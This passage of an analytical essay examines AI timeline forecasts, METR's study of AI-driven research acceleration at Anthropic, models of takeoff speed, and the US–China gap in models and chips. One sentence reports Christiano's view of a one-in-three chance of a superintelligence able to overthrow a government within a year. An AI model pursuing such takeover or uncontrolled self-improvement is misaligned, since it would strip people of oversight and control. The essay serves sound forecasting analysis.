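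Such a large error is easy to make because no particular level of revenue corresponds to replacing a company's programmers. A company can also increase its sales without better AI, for example by shifting computing power from its researchers to its customers. AI Futures Project expected revenue growth to slow and assumed a rate of five- to sevenfold a year, although Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years.

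Kokotajlo was struck that his three anchors gave nearly the same date for the AC, and this made him somewhat more confident. However, counting the agreement as three confirmations would be a natural mistake.

 

The same person chose the numbers for all three. AI Futures Project acknowledged that its authors may have leaned towards values that confirmed what they already believed, although they tried to choose the values before looking at the results.

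### How the dates moved

AI Futures Project has changed its forecast four times since it published *AI 2027*, and the changes have gone in both directions.

| Forecast | Milestone | Date | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2027–2028 in the model; Lifland's own median was 2030 | – |
| December 2025 | AC | Kokotajlo late 2029, Lifland mid-2032 | A new model with less help from AI before full automation |
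| April 2026 | AC | Kokotajlo mid-2028, Lifland mid-2030 | Faster progress in coding |
| August 2026 | AC | Slightly earlier than in April | Uplift and revenue anchors added |
| November 2026 | SAR | Probably 2027, according to all the authors | METR's study of Anthropic |

The December 2025 revision moved the model's date for full coding automation three to five years later. The change came mostly from rebuilding the part of the model that describes how AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding, rather than from new events. The rebuilt part gives a much smaller speed-up in that period. Kokotajlo still felt intuitively that full coding automation was at most five years away, but he mostly deferred to the model. Lifland added about a year and a half to the model's date, mainly to allow for undiscovered mistakes.

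Four months later, new evidence reversed much of the change. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the time-horizon doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also cut the time horizon he required of an AC from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was bringing in over $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release. The authors also gave some weight to researchers at AI companies who kept predicting that automation was close.

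In August, the new anchors barely changed the forecast dates but made the authors more confident in them. Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, put the chance of a SAR before 2029 at 50%, but revised that forecast less than three months later.

### METR's study of Anthropic

Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR investigated, at Anthropic's invitation, how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It published the results on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR takes no payment for such work, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, though AI companies give it free use of their models.

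METR had unusually deep access to Anthropic. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of what it saw, which includes test scores for unreleased models, records of compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff surveys and figures on code output. METR also interviewed about 15 important employees. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

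METR's main measurement used Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Since October 2025, scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). From all its evidence, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. It said it would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

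Outsiders couldn't easily have seen this. Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* looked at the public index earlier in 2026, when outside estimates put Mythos Preview on the existing trend. Anthropic's published estimate for the model Haiku 5.5 was an acceleration of 1.7. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that METR got a higher figure by including models that Anthropic had finished training but not released, three of them since July.

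METR estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that the acceleration didn't come from faster growth in training compute. This estimate is much less certain than the acceleration itself, because it depends on what Anthropic would have achieved without AI, which nobody can observe. METR thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. It also learned that AI was mostly assisting Anthropic's researchers and had not yet replaced them. In informal polls, employees said the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR considered this very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). In May, METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's staff surveys, finding that the company had counted a missing answer as a "no" and recommending larger samples.

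Readers can't check most of this because Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information from the roughly 100-page report, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the decision in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. He accepted that the removals made METR's work harder to check, agreed with many of METR's conclusions, and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis.

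According to METR's summary, reprinted in German by uncutnews.ch as *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, the true acceleration may be smaller than METR estimated because the index favours tasks with checkable answers, or because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow and makes a poor baseline. It may also be larger, because some growth rates had risen again very recently. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about bottlenecks several times during the study and was not confident.

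### From the study to a date of 2027

Five days after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) said in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a SAR in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows AI down. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI at least as good as top experts at virtually everything (TED-AI) would arrive before 2028. METR's report was the biggest of the many influences they cited for the new forecast.

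They converted METR's estimates into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI alone. (Eighty per cent of a doubling, if the causes multiply, is 2 to the power of 0.8, or about 1.74.) Making each employee 1.7 times as productive would have a smaller effect, because faster workers still have to wait for experiments. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that researchers would have to work about five times as fast to double the overall pace of progress, or about eight times as fast under the AI Futures Model. If the relationship is a power law, researchers would have to work between 3.4 and 5 times as fast for a 1.7-fold acceleration.

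The forecasters had not expected AI to be speeding up progress this much by November. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group, the August model gave this less than a 4% chance. Others were less surprised. Anthropic had estimated an acceleration of at least 1.5 about six weeks before METR's report, and thezvi argued that anyone who now had to change their forecast a lot had been ignoring what the companies were telling them.

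To produce new dates, Lifland and colleagues extended several recent trends and also reused their old model.

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
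| A simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson, if better software alone can sustain the acceleration | Some time in 2027 |
| The AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations that match a 1.7-fold acceleration | February 2027 |

The last method uses the AI Futures Model, which runs many simulations, each with different values for the unknown quantities. The method keeps only the simulations in which AI's contribution in November 2026 matches METR's estimate, and records when a SAR arrives in each. Also requiring a contribution of only 1.2 in May made the dates later, because the remaining simulations had slower growth.

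This procedure treats METR's estimate as certain. A forecaster who trusts the August model might instead start with a 4% chance that the acceleration is real. If METR would report such a result 80% of the time if the acceleration were real and 20% of the time if it weren't, that chance rises to 0.032 ÷ (0.032 + 0.192), or about 14%. To be nearly sure, the forecaster has to think either that METR is much more reliable than this or that the August model was badly wrong. It seems likely that the model was badly wrong, but that is also a reason not to rely on its few surviving simulations. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong and reached no firm conclusion.

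The other methods give fairly similar dates, although several depend on data from Anthropic. If its staff exaggerate, or if its index overstates real ability, several of the dates are too early. But most of these methods don't account for any further speed-up from automation, which would make the dates earlier.

### A simpler model with later dates

Kwa's model, which he built in about 15 hours and published in February 2026, has 8 parameters where the AI Futures Model had 33. Its median date for automating over 99% of AI research is late 2032, according to its summary, or mid-2032, according to a later passage. Research output depends on human labour L, compute C and the share of research tasks that AI has automated, f:

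research output = [L ÷ (1 − f)]^α × C^ζ

When AI has automated half the tasks, people concentrate on the other half, so each remaining task gets twice as much labour. The exponent α measures how much extra labour helps, and ζ measures how much extra compute helps. As AI improves, the fraction of tasks automated, f, rises along an S-shaped curve, quickly in the middle and slowly near the top.

Kwa deliberately made the model cautious. In the model, AI never automates all of the work, people always remain the bottleneck, and AI's superhuman research taste never speeds up progress further. The results depend most on how quickly new ideas get harder to find and how much better AI must become to automate more tasks. Even so, METR's note suggests that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or somebody slows it down.

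The model came out nine months before METR's Anthropic study, and the two are hard to reconcile. Kwa assumed that AI had automated 25–50% of research tasks (f) in January 2026, and that α was at most 0.35. At that value, a 1.7-fold acceleration requires f to be about 78%, and a smaller α requires a higher f. Automation may have gone much further in ten months than the model suggests, or labour may matter more than Kwa thought. Either would bring his date forward. METR's estimate may also be too high. Kwa converted Anthropic's code output into an uplift of about 2.8 for the second quarter of 2026, which would give an acceleration of about 1.4 at the same α, near the bottom of METR's range.

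### Task data from OpenAI and Google

Naam argued in November 2026 that benchmark-based forecasts overstate what AI can do in real research. OpenAI had published monthly figures on how often its AI succeeded at its researchers' own tasks, sorted by length, and Google DeepMind had released a similar chart. At Google, AI succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes. At OpenAI, it reached the same success rate on tasks of about 16 minutes, after Naam adjusted the length upwards for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. Time horizons estimated from ECI scores were 41 times as long as Google's figure and 33 times as long as OpenAI's.

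Naam acknowledges that part of the gap arises because METR times generally skilled programmers, while a specialist who knows the code might finish up to ten times as fast. Even after allowing for a tenfold difference, AI would be at a third or a quarter of the expected level.

A fixed gap wouldn't matter much to a forecast, because a factor of 33 is about five doublings, which at four months each would delay the milestone by 20 months. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal time horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. If that continues, AI will take far longer than 20 months to catch up. A few months of data from one company can't settle this, and researchers may give AI harder tasks as it improves, which would make its progress look slower than it is.

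Short time horizons are also compatible with a large uplift. A researcher who hands an AI dozens of 15-minute tasks a day may work much faster without ever trusting it with a week-long project. METR found that Anthropic mostly uses AI in this way. Naam's figures therefore weaken the time-horizon anchor more than the uplift anchor. They are still a reason for caution when dating a SAR, which has to run long projects without people.

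### Whether spending explains the acceleration

According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to account for much of the acceleration in Anthropic's progress, and they left open how much came from AI. Naam added that much of the publicly visible acceleration came from Anthropic catching up with its competitors.

METR is confident that training compute wasn't responsible, but Anthropic could also have spent more on staff, data or experiments, and METR said it might have underestimated causes other than AI. The two accounts overlap, since METR assigns about a fifth of the current acceleration to other causes, but they differ on which cause is larger.

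The date of a SAR depends a good deal on whether the acceleration comes mainly from AI or from money. If it comes from AI, each better model speeds up work on the next, and the straight-line forecasts that give 2027 may be too late. If it comes from money, progress will speed up further only while spending grows faster and faster, and investors will eventually stop paying for that.

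## Modelling how fast the takeoff runs

An Automated Coder doesn't give a company more chips for its experiments. The speed of takeoff then depends on how much progress the company can get from the chips it has, and on whether each improvement makes the next one easier or harder to find.

### Faster coding and scarce chips

Suppose a research team spends half its time writing code and the other half waiting for experiments to finish. If coding became instant, the team would work twice as fast, and no further improvement in coding would help. Real teams have some ways around this. With plenty of programmers, they could check code more carefully before an expensive run, or try ideas on small models first. Forecasters therefore often use a formula in which extra labour partly makes up for a lack of chips. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, uses this one, where ∝ means "is proportional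 to":

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If AI multiplied research labour by 100 and the company got no more chips, software progress would speed up about 12.6-fold. The formula sets no upper limit on the speed-up, so it may overestimate it. In the AI Futures Model, better coding matters less and less once a shortage of compute delays experiments.

Greenblatt was very unsure how much full automation would speed up progress. In 2025 his median guess was a speedup of about 20-fold for a few months or years. His 25th-percentile guess was that progress would be barely faster than before, most likely because a shortage of chips would hold back even brilliant AI researchers.

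In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) applies Greenblatt's formula to the acceleration METR measured. Under the formula, doubling labour speeds up progress by 46%, and doubling chips as well raises that to 100%. A company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more chips too. After accounting for extra chips to run experiments, Tadepalli attributes less than half of Anthropic's acceleration to AI, compared with METR's estimate of about 80%.

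If Tadepalli is right, a fast takeoff will be harder to sustain than METR's figure suggests. A company can move chips from its customers to its researchers, but only until it runs out of chips to move, and it can't buy twice as many every few weeks. METR's analysis of such bottlenecks might help settle the matter, but thezvi points out that it is among the evidence Anthropic removed.

### Research taste

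When chips are scarce, a company can still progress faster by choosing better experiments. The AI Futures Model therefore concentrates on research taste, measured in standard deviations on the human scale. About one researcher in six is more than one standard deviation above the average. In the August 2026 version, Lifland's median estimate was that AI gains 2.3 standard deviations of taste per year of progress at the recent pace. Halstead's was 2.69 and Kokotajlo's 3. All three assumed that the best researchers get roughly four times as much value from each experiment as the median researcher.

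Suppose the best researcher is three standard deviations above the median. At Kokotajlo's rate, an AI with the taste of a median researcher would match the best one after a year of progress at the old pace, and the company would get four times as much from the same chips. That progress would take less than a calendar year if AI was already speeding up research.

Taste matters even more after SAR, because an AI with better taste finds better algorithms, which produce an AI with still better taste. If taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find, each doubling of AI's abilities takes less time than the last, even without more chips or better coding. AI Futures Project calls this a taste-only singularity. If taste improves more slowly than ideas get harder to find, progress continues but slows down. In its simulations, some takeoffs go from SAR to superintelligence in months, while others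 fizzle out until the company gets more compute.

The model treats taste as a single skill, but there is a good case for splitting it in two. A researcher needs to judge whether a gain in a small experiment will survive in a large one, and an AI can practise this because the answer comes back quickly. It is harder to judge whether a higher test score means that an AI is more useful, because finding out may take months of real use. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) presents a model in which AI gains 3 standard deviations a year on the first kind of judgement and only 0.5 on the second, and TED-AI arrives in February 2029. If AI gains 3 a year on both, TED-AI arrives in June 2027, close to the AI Futures Project's median of July.

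The 0.5 is an assumption, so the 20-month delay only illustrates what slow learning would do. But the other forecasters have little evidence for a rate of 3 on this kind of judgement either. The tests of research taste that influenced them used tasks with checkable answers, where AI should learn fastest.

### A growth law

Economists have a compact way to describe this contest between better researchers and harder ideas. Let A be the level of a company's software, meaning how much it can get from a given amount of compute, and let E be its research effort. Then:

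growth rate of A ∝ E^λ × A^(−β)

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort helps. If λ were 1, doubling the effort would double the pace of progress. λ is usually lower, because researchers duplicate each other's work and wait for the same chips. Greenblatt's formula, with compute held fixed, amounts to a λ of 0.55. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. At a given level of effort, each doubling of A divides the pace of progress by 2^β.

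While people do the research, E grows only as fast as the company can hire. Once AI does all of it, better software also means more researchers. If a new algorithm halves the compute that each AI researcher needs, the company can run twice as many on the same chips. So E becomes proportional to A, and the law simplifies:

growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ−β)

Each doubling of A therefore takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. If λ is larger than β, the doublings get shorter. If β is larger, they get longer. Suppose the first doubling takes three months, and consider how long it takes to get ten doublings, which is about a thousandfold improvement:

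| λ | β | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.81 | 2.4 months | 2 weeks | 14 months |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 3 months | 3 months | 30 months |
| 0.6 | 0.75 | 1.11 | 3.3 months | 7.6 months | 50 months |

A fairly small change in β lengthens the takeoff from just over a year to more than four years. The second doubling differs by less than a month between the fastest and slowest cases, so someone watching the start of a takeoff might struggle to tell which case they were in.

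The law breaks down if extended too far. In the fastest case, each doubling takes so much less time than the last that A would become infinite after 16 months. Real progress has to stop at some limit. The AI Futures Model includes one, but in its results the limit usually makes little difference to how soon superintelligence arrives.

The law also leaves out growth in compute, which matters a lot in a slow takeoff. ronbodkin assumes that compute grows about 2.8-fold a year. If the pace of progress also depends on compute raised to the power of 0.4, the extra chips would almost exactly cancel the rising difficulty of ideas in the slowest case in the table. Each doubling would keep taking about three months, so all ten would take 30 months instead of 50. Compute growth would speed up a very short takeoff much less, because the company wouldn't have time to install many new chips.

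### How much anyone knows about the exponents

Takeoff accelerates without extra compute only if λ ÷ β, which researchers call r, is greater than 1. The main attempt to estimate r is Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, which the research organisation Forethought published in 2025. They first compared the yearly fall in the compute AI needs to reach the same performance with the growth in research effort. They then raised the estimate because research also gives AI new abilities, which efficiency measures don't capture.

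Davidson and Houlden's median estimate for r was 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. If λ is 0.6 and the first doubling takes three months, ten doublings take 11 months at the top of that range and nearly 150 years at the bottom, though nobody expects the slower result because compute would keep growing. Davidson and Houlden put the chance of fitting more than three years of AI progress into less than one year at about 60%, and the chance of fitting in more than ten years of progress at about 20%.

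Past data can't narrow the range of plausible takeoff speeds much. AI companies hired more researchers and bought more chips at the same time, so it is hard to tell which produced the gains. A takeoff would bring a huge increase in labour with hardly any increase in chips, and there is no past period like that to learn from.

AI Futures Project prefers to estimate the quality of AI's research taste, because it expects taste to drive any takeoff that relies on software alone. This requires three numbers: how much more the best researchers get from an experiment than the median researcher does, how quickly AI's taste improves, and how quickly ideas get harder to find. To estimate how quickly taste improves, the organisation looked at how fast AI had moved from weak to strong human performance on other measures. Research taste may follow the same pattern, but it may also be harder to learn than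 most of the abilities measured. The organisation acknowledges that many of its model's inputs are intuitive guesses.

### The takeoff in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* came with a separate takeoff forecast that used a simpler method. The forecasters estimated how long the company's human researchers would need to get from each milestone to the next without AI or extra compute. They then divided this time by how much AI would speed up research, letting the speed-up grow as research progressed.

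The forecast includes one more milestone, the superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR). The gap between the SIAR and the company's best researcher is twice the gap between that researcher and the median one. The table's last column can be calculated from the other two if the speed-up grows by a steady percentage as research advances.

| Milestone | Speed-up of algorithmic progress | Time human researchers would need from the previous milestone | Time with AI |
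|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 times | – | – |
| SAR | 25 times | 4 years | 5 months |
| SIAR | 250 times | 19 years | 4 months |
| Superintelligence | 2,000 times | 95 years | 2 months |

In the scenario, the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027 and superintelligence around the end of the year. AI does 118 years' worth of human research in about ten months.

The calculation is easy to follow, but its inputs are very hard to check. The 95-year figure is a guess, because nobody knows how to build a superintelligence or has data on how long today's researchers would take to do it unaided. The result depends just as much on the speed-ups. With speed-ups of 10, 50 and 200 for the last three milestones, the same human estimates would give a takeoff of about two and a half years.

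The forecasters also needed a value for r, which describes how quickly returns to research diminish. They derived it from their guess about the gap between a superhuman coder and a SAR, a method that AI Futures Project now calls crude. The resulting value implied that each doubling of the speed-up would take about 0.7 times as long as the last. The acceleration in *AI 2027* therefore depends heavily on their guess about that gap.

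### The slower model of December 2025

When the organisation rebuilt its model around research taste, the modelled takeoff became slower. In the median case, taste alone no longer produces an accelerating takeoff, because each doubling takes 20% longer than the one before. Starting from a three-month doubling, ten doublings would take about six and a half years at that rate, compared with ten months at the rate in *AI 2027*. The full model's takeoff is faster because it also includes growing compute and some help from better coding.

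The simulations vary widely around the median. In 38% of them, taste alone makes doublings get faster, and in 17% they speed up at least as sharply as in *AI 2027*. The latter share rises to 35% among simulations in which a superhuman coder arrives in 2027, because some assumptions make AI more helpful both before and after it automates coding. Forecasters who moved their dates to 2027 after METR's study therefore have some reason to expect a faster takeoff too, if they accept this part of the model.

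Lifland adjusted the model's results to allow for things it left out. These were his probabilities in December 2025 for the time from AC to superintelligence:

| Time from AC to superintelligence | Model with Lifland's settings | Lifland's own view |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 year | 26% | 30% |
| Less than 3 years | 43% | 60% |

He thought a takeoff of under a year was a serious possibility, but less likely than one of more than three years, which he gave a 40% chance. A scenario that describes only a ten-month takeoff leaves out most of this distribution.

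Kokotajlo also shifted the model's results towards faster takeoffs, although he trusted it less on takeoff speed than on dates. He expected little evidence about speed to appear in 2026, and thought that disagreements about how to build such models mattered more than the exact value of any input. METR's study proved him partly wrong about the evidence, but it measured how much AI helps while people still run the research, and the fast and slow cases differ mainly in what happens after that.

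### Training runs and other delays

When an AI company's researchers find a better training method, the company has to train a new AI to benefit from it, which takes time and a large amount of compute. Until August 2026, the AI Futures Model left out this delay and treated each discovery as if the company could use it immediately.

The August version simulates the training of the company's leading model, which made takeoff somewhat slower and a very fast one less likely. The growth law shows why training time mainly delays fast takeoffs. In the 14-month case above, the tenth doubling takes two weeks. If training each improved AI took at least two months, and no doubling could be shorter than that, the same ten doublings would take about 21 months. The 30-month and 50-month cases wouldn't change, because none of their doublings takes less than two months.

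A company could reduce the delay by training smaller models or by updating an existing model instead of starting again, but it would give up some of the improvement. The revised forecasting model also lets forecasters estimate what would happen if a government restricted training compute, which the earlier version couldn't represent well.

Other steps may also have to happen one after another, however many AIs are working. An experiment may need weeks of training before it shows anything, and researchers may need its result before they can design the next. Halstead worried that real research has more of these steps than any simple model includes, so he made the takeoff from AC to TED-AI last at least six months in a randomly chosen quarter of his simulations. The forecasters had only just noticed that they had left out training time, which is a decent reason to think they have missed something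 similar.

### Better chips and more factories

The AI Futures Model also leaves out some things that would speed up takeoff. It projects growth in compute from existing trends, so even AIs far better than any human engineer do not speed up chip design in the model. A company with such AIs could use them to improve chip designs, then to run chip factories more efficiently, and eventually to automate the construction of factories and power stations.

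These improvements take longer than software improvements because somebody has to build and install the hardware. They would therefore matter most when software progress had stalled for lack of chips. This is the main reason Lifland added 17 percentage points to the chance of a takeoff within three years but only 4 to the chance of one within a year. He also expected companies with an enormous supply of AI labour to move towards research that needs less compute, another effect the model leaves out.

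Halstead dealt with hardware by capping takeoff length. In each simulation, the cap on the time from AC to TED-AI is two years, five years, ten years or none, with equal probability. The caps shorten the longest takeoffs and his six-month minimum lengthens the shortest, so intermediate lengths become more likely. This seems sensible, though the particular numbers are again guesses.

### Yudkowsky, Christiano and the older dispute

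People were arguing about takeoff speed long before these models existed. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued for a fast takeoff. He asked what return a system would get from using its intelligence to become more intelligent. Human evolution was one of his main examples. Our brains are only a few times the size of a chimpanzee's and similar in structure, but people can do vastly more, which suggests that modest improvements can have very large effects.

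Paul Christiano replied in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) that progress would probably be continuous. He argued that before anyone builds an AI that transforms research, people will already be using a slightly worse one that transforms it slightly less. He defined a slow takeoff as one in which the world economy doubles in four years before it first doubles in one. This is slower than the takeoff Yudkowsky described, but much faster than recent growth, at which the world economy takes more than 20 years to double.

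Much of the dispute was about whether progress would jump, which is a separate question from how fast it would be. In the growth law, A rises smoothly even when it doubles every two weeks. So far, events have looked more like Christiano's picture of smooth progress. AI was already speeding up Anthropic's research while people still directed it, and no single model took over all at once. But we can infer little from this about how fast progress will become.

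### Christiano's lectures

In November 2026, Christiano gave the Hinton Lectures, a series of three public talks in Toronto. He had joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation by then, but he spoke only for himself. He expected AI to improve much faster within a year or two, as it began to automate AI research.

He was not certain that this would last. Two months before the lectures, he had put the chance of a sustained acceleration at 50%. By the second lecture, on 10 November, he had raised it to about two thirds, while describing the data as low-confidence, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). Among other trends, he cited results from a Center for AI Safety test in which AI attempts freelance jobs that take about ten hours. The share of acceptable results rose from under 2% to around 40% in a year.

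His main comparison was with mathematics, where he said AI had produced more progress in October 2026 than in the previous decade. He asked what would happen if machine learning went the same way. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that he considered the two fields similar. He acknowledged that machine learning is messier and more constrained by compute, but pointed out that it also gets much more money and attention because AI companies are trying hard to automate it.

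The comparison is good evidence that AI can move very quickly from helping experts to outdoing them. It is weaker evidence about the speed of takeoff, because mathematics has almost none of the constraints that slow AI research. An AI can check a formal proof with little compute, and proving a new theorem doesn't require a training run. A company needs a lot of compute and time to test whether a training method works at scale.

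Christiano agreed that progress can't continue at the current pace forever, but he saw no real evidence that it would slow within four years and thought it was reasonably likely to continue for another ten before any slowdown. In a podcast interview that month, he said there was "a reasonable chance" of AI much better than humans at almost everything within a year. His interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, summarised his view as a one-in-three chance that within that year, if nobody slows down, there will be a superintelligence that could overthrow the government (thezvi, 2026, *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*).

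This takeoff is much shorter than most people would expect from the best-known advocate of a slow one. It still fits his earlier claim that progress would be continuous, and his two-thirds estimate leaves a one-in-three chance that the acceleration doesn't last. Others who take METR's results seriously are more cautious. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some forecasters now treat superintelligence that year as the baseline. He warns that small changes in how fast progress accelerates can dramatically shift the timeline, and says a plan should work whether or not takeoff comes in 2027.

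## Measuring the gap between the rivals

The leading country's advantage from a fast takeoff depends on how far ahead it is when takeoff begins. A scenario therefore needs a starting gap between American and Chinese AI and a rule for how that gap changes. Forecasters usually state the gap as a lag, the number of months by which China's best AI trails America's. To measure it, they take a Chinese model's test score and look up when an American model first reached that score.

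### How far behind China is

Most 2026 estimates of the gap fall between three and seven months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives one of the lowest, based on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours gives one of the highest. Epoch AI has published figures at both ends of that range.

| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
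|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Best open-weight model (Chinese) with public closed models, on one index | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open-weight with closed models, on the ECI | 4 months |
| AI Futures Project, August 2026 | Chinese with American models, on the ECI | About 4 months, arguably more |
| 80,000 Hours, late 2026 | Chinese with American models, on dozens of tests | 6.5 months |
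| Epoch AI, average for 2023–2025 | Chinese with American models, on the ECI | 7 months (range: 4 to 14) |

Some of the difference comes from timing. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading Chinese model, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because 29 days had passed without a better Chinese release. An estimate made just after a big Chinese release shows a smaller gap than one made just before the next.

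The size of the lag also depends on how it is measured. Epoch AI's four-month lag corresponds to 8 points on the ECI, but by Epoch AI's count the best models have been gaining about 14 points a year, so 8 points should be about seven months of progress. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) gets the shorter figure because it measures from the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better, so small differences in score count as ties.

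The measured gap can double depending on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?* gives a lag of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones, which developers can't train their models to pass. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up?* describes how the gap also seems to vanish on old tests once every good model gets nearly full marks.

Percentages are even harder to interpret. The gap was 2.7% in Stanford's AI Index, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026). In late November, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 28% below the leading American model on Artificial Analysis's main index, but only 8% below on the index Raschka used.

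Short-term trends in the lag are not much use either. In September, Mozilla used METR's time horizons to estimate that open models were 4.4 months behind closed ones, according to *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* in Tom's Hardware. Open models' time horizons were doubling every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 for closed models. If both rates had continued, open models would have taken the lead in a little over a year. Instead, the gap on Artificial Analysis's index grew from 3 points to 18 by late November, partly because Anthropic released better models and partly because Artificial Analysis changed the tests.

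All these estimates use public models, but a takeoff would depend on the models companies use internally, such as the unreleased Anthropic models in METR's study. If American companies hold back their best models for three months and Chinese companies release theirs at once, the public figures understate the lag by three months. Chinese companies may hold models back too, so the correction could be smaller. AI Futures Project had another reason to think four months was too low. In August, a four-month lag implied that China already had a model as good as Mythos Preview, but China didn't seem to have one.

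scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, also distinguishes how long ago America had today's Chinese abilities from how long China will need to reach today's American ones. The two figures are equal only if China takes as long over the next stretch as America did. If AI speeds up American research more than Chinese research, the second will be longer. A government deciding whether it can afford a pause needs the second figure, but nearly all published estimates give the first.

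Six months, the figure in *AI 2027*, still seems a reasonable starting point, with a range of perhaps three to nine.

### A large gap in chips

The gap in computing power is much wider. *AI 2027* gave China about 12% of the world's AI compute. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* gives the United States 75% and China 15% of the performance of the world's AI chip clusters in May 2025, a ratio of five to one. 80,000 Hours puts the ratio at roughly 16 to one in late 2026. If the United States still has about 75%, China has less than 5%. The gap may have widened, or the estimates may differ on whether a chip that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia counts as China's.

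Even 16 times the compute doesn't buy a very long lead, because the compute behind the best models grows so quickly. Suppose two countries know the same algorithms, and the leader's effective compute grows by a factor of g each year. Then:

lag in months = 12 × log(compute ratio) ÷ log(g)

If g is 10, a ratio of 16 gives a lag of about 14 months. Researchers cited by 80,000 Hours estimated about 13 months from compute alone. The lag depends on the logarithm of the ratio, so large changes in compute have modest effects. Halving China's compute again would add less than four months.

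That still leaves a lag about twice as long as the one 80,000 Hours reports. It attributes the difference to distillation, in which a developer asks a stronger model a huge number of questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that distillation closes about half the gap, which is like giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. The formula gives the same result, because quadrupling their chips cuts the ratio from 16 to 4, and the logarithm of 4 is half that of 16.

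### Learning from the leader

Anthropic reported in February 2026 that three Chinese companies had exchanged more than 16 million messages with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to LawAI. Anthropic later said that Alibaba alone had exchanged over 151 million in three months. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, calls this adversarial distillation to distinguish it from ordinary distillation, which developers use to make smaller versions of their own models.

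Nobody knows how much these messages helped. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* finds the likely effect of the February campaigns very mixed. Much distillation is routine data processing that several other models could do. Chinese companies can also save money in other ways. American companies pay enormous sums for new reinforcement-learning environments (simulated tasks on which a model practises), and Interconnects reports that followers buy them later at a steep discount.

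A White House memorandum of April 2026 said that distilled copies match the original model only on selected benchmarks. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this was no longer reliably true, and cited the cybersecurity skills of the Chinese model GLM 5.1 as a counterexample.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes two further options for a company with a tenth of its rivals' compute: copying published advances and finding its own. DeepSeek, for example, became famous for getting more out of fewer chips. But copying mainly helps a company catch up, since a follower can't copy what the leader hasn't done yet.

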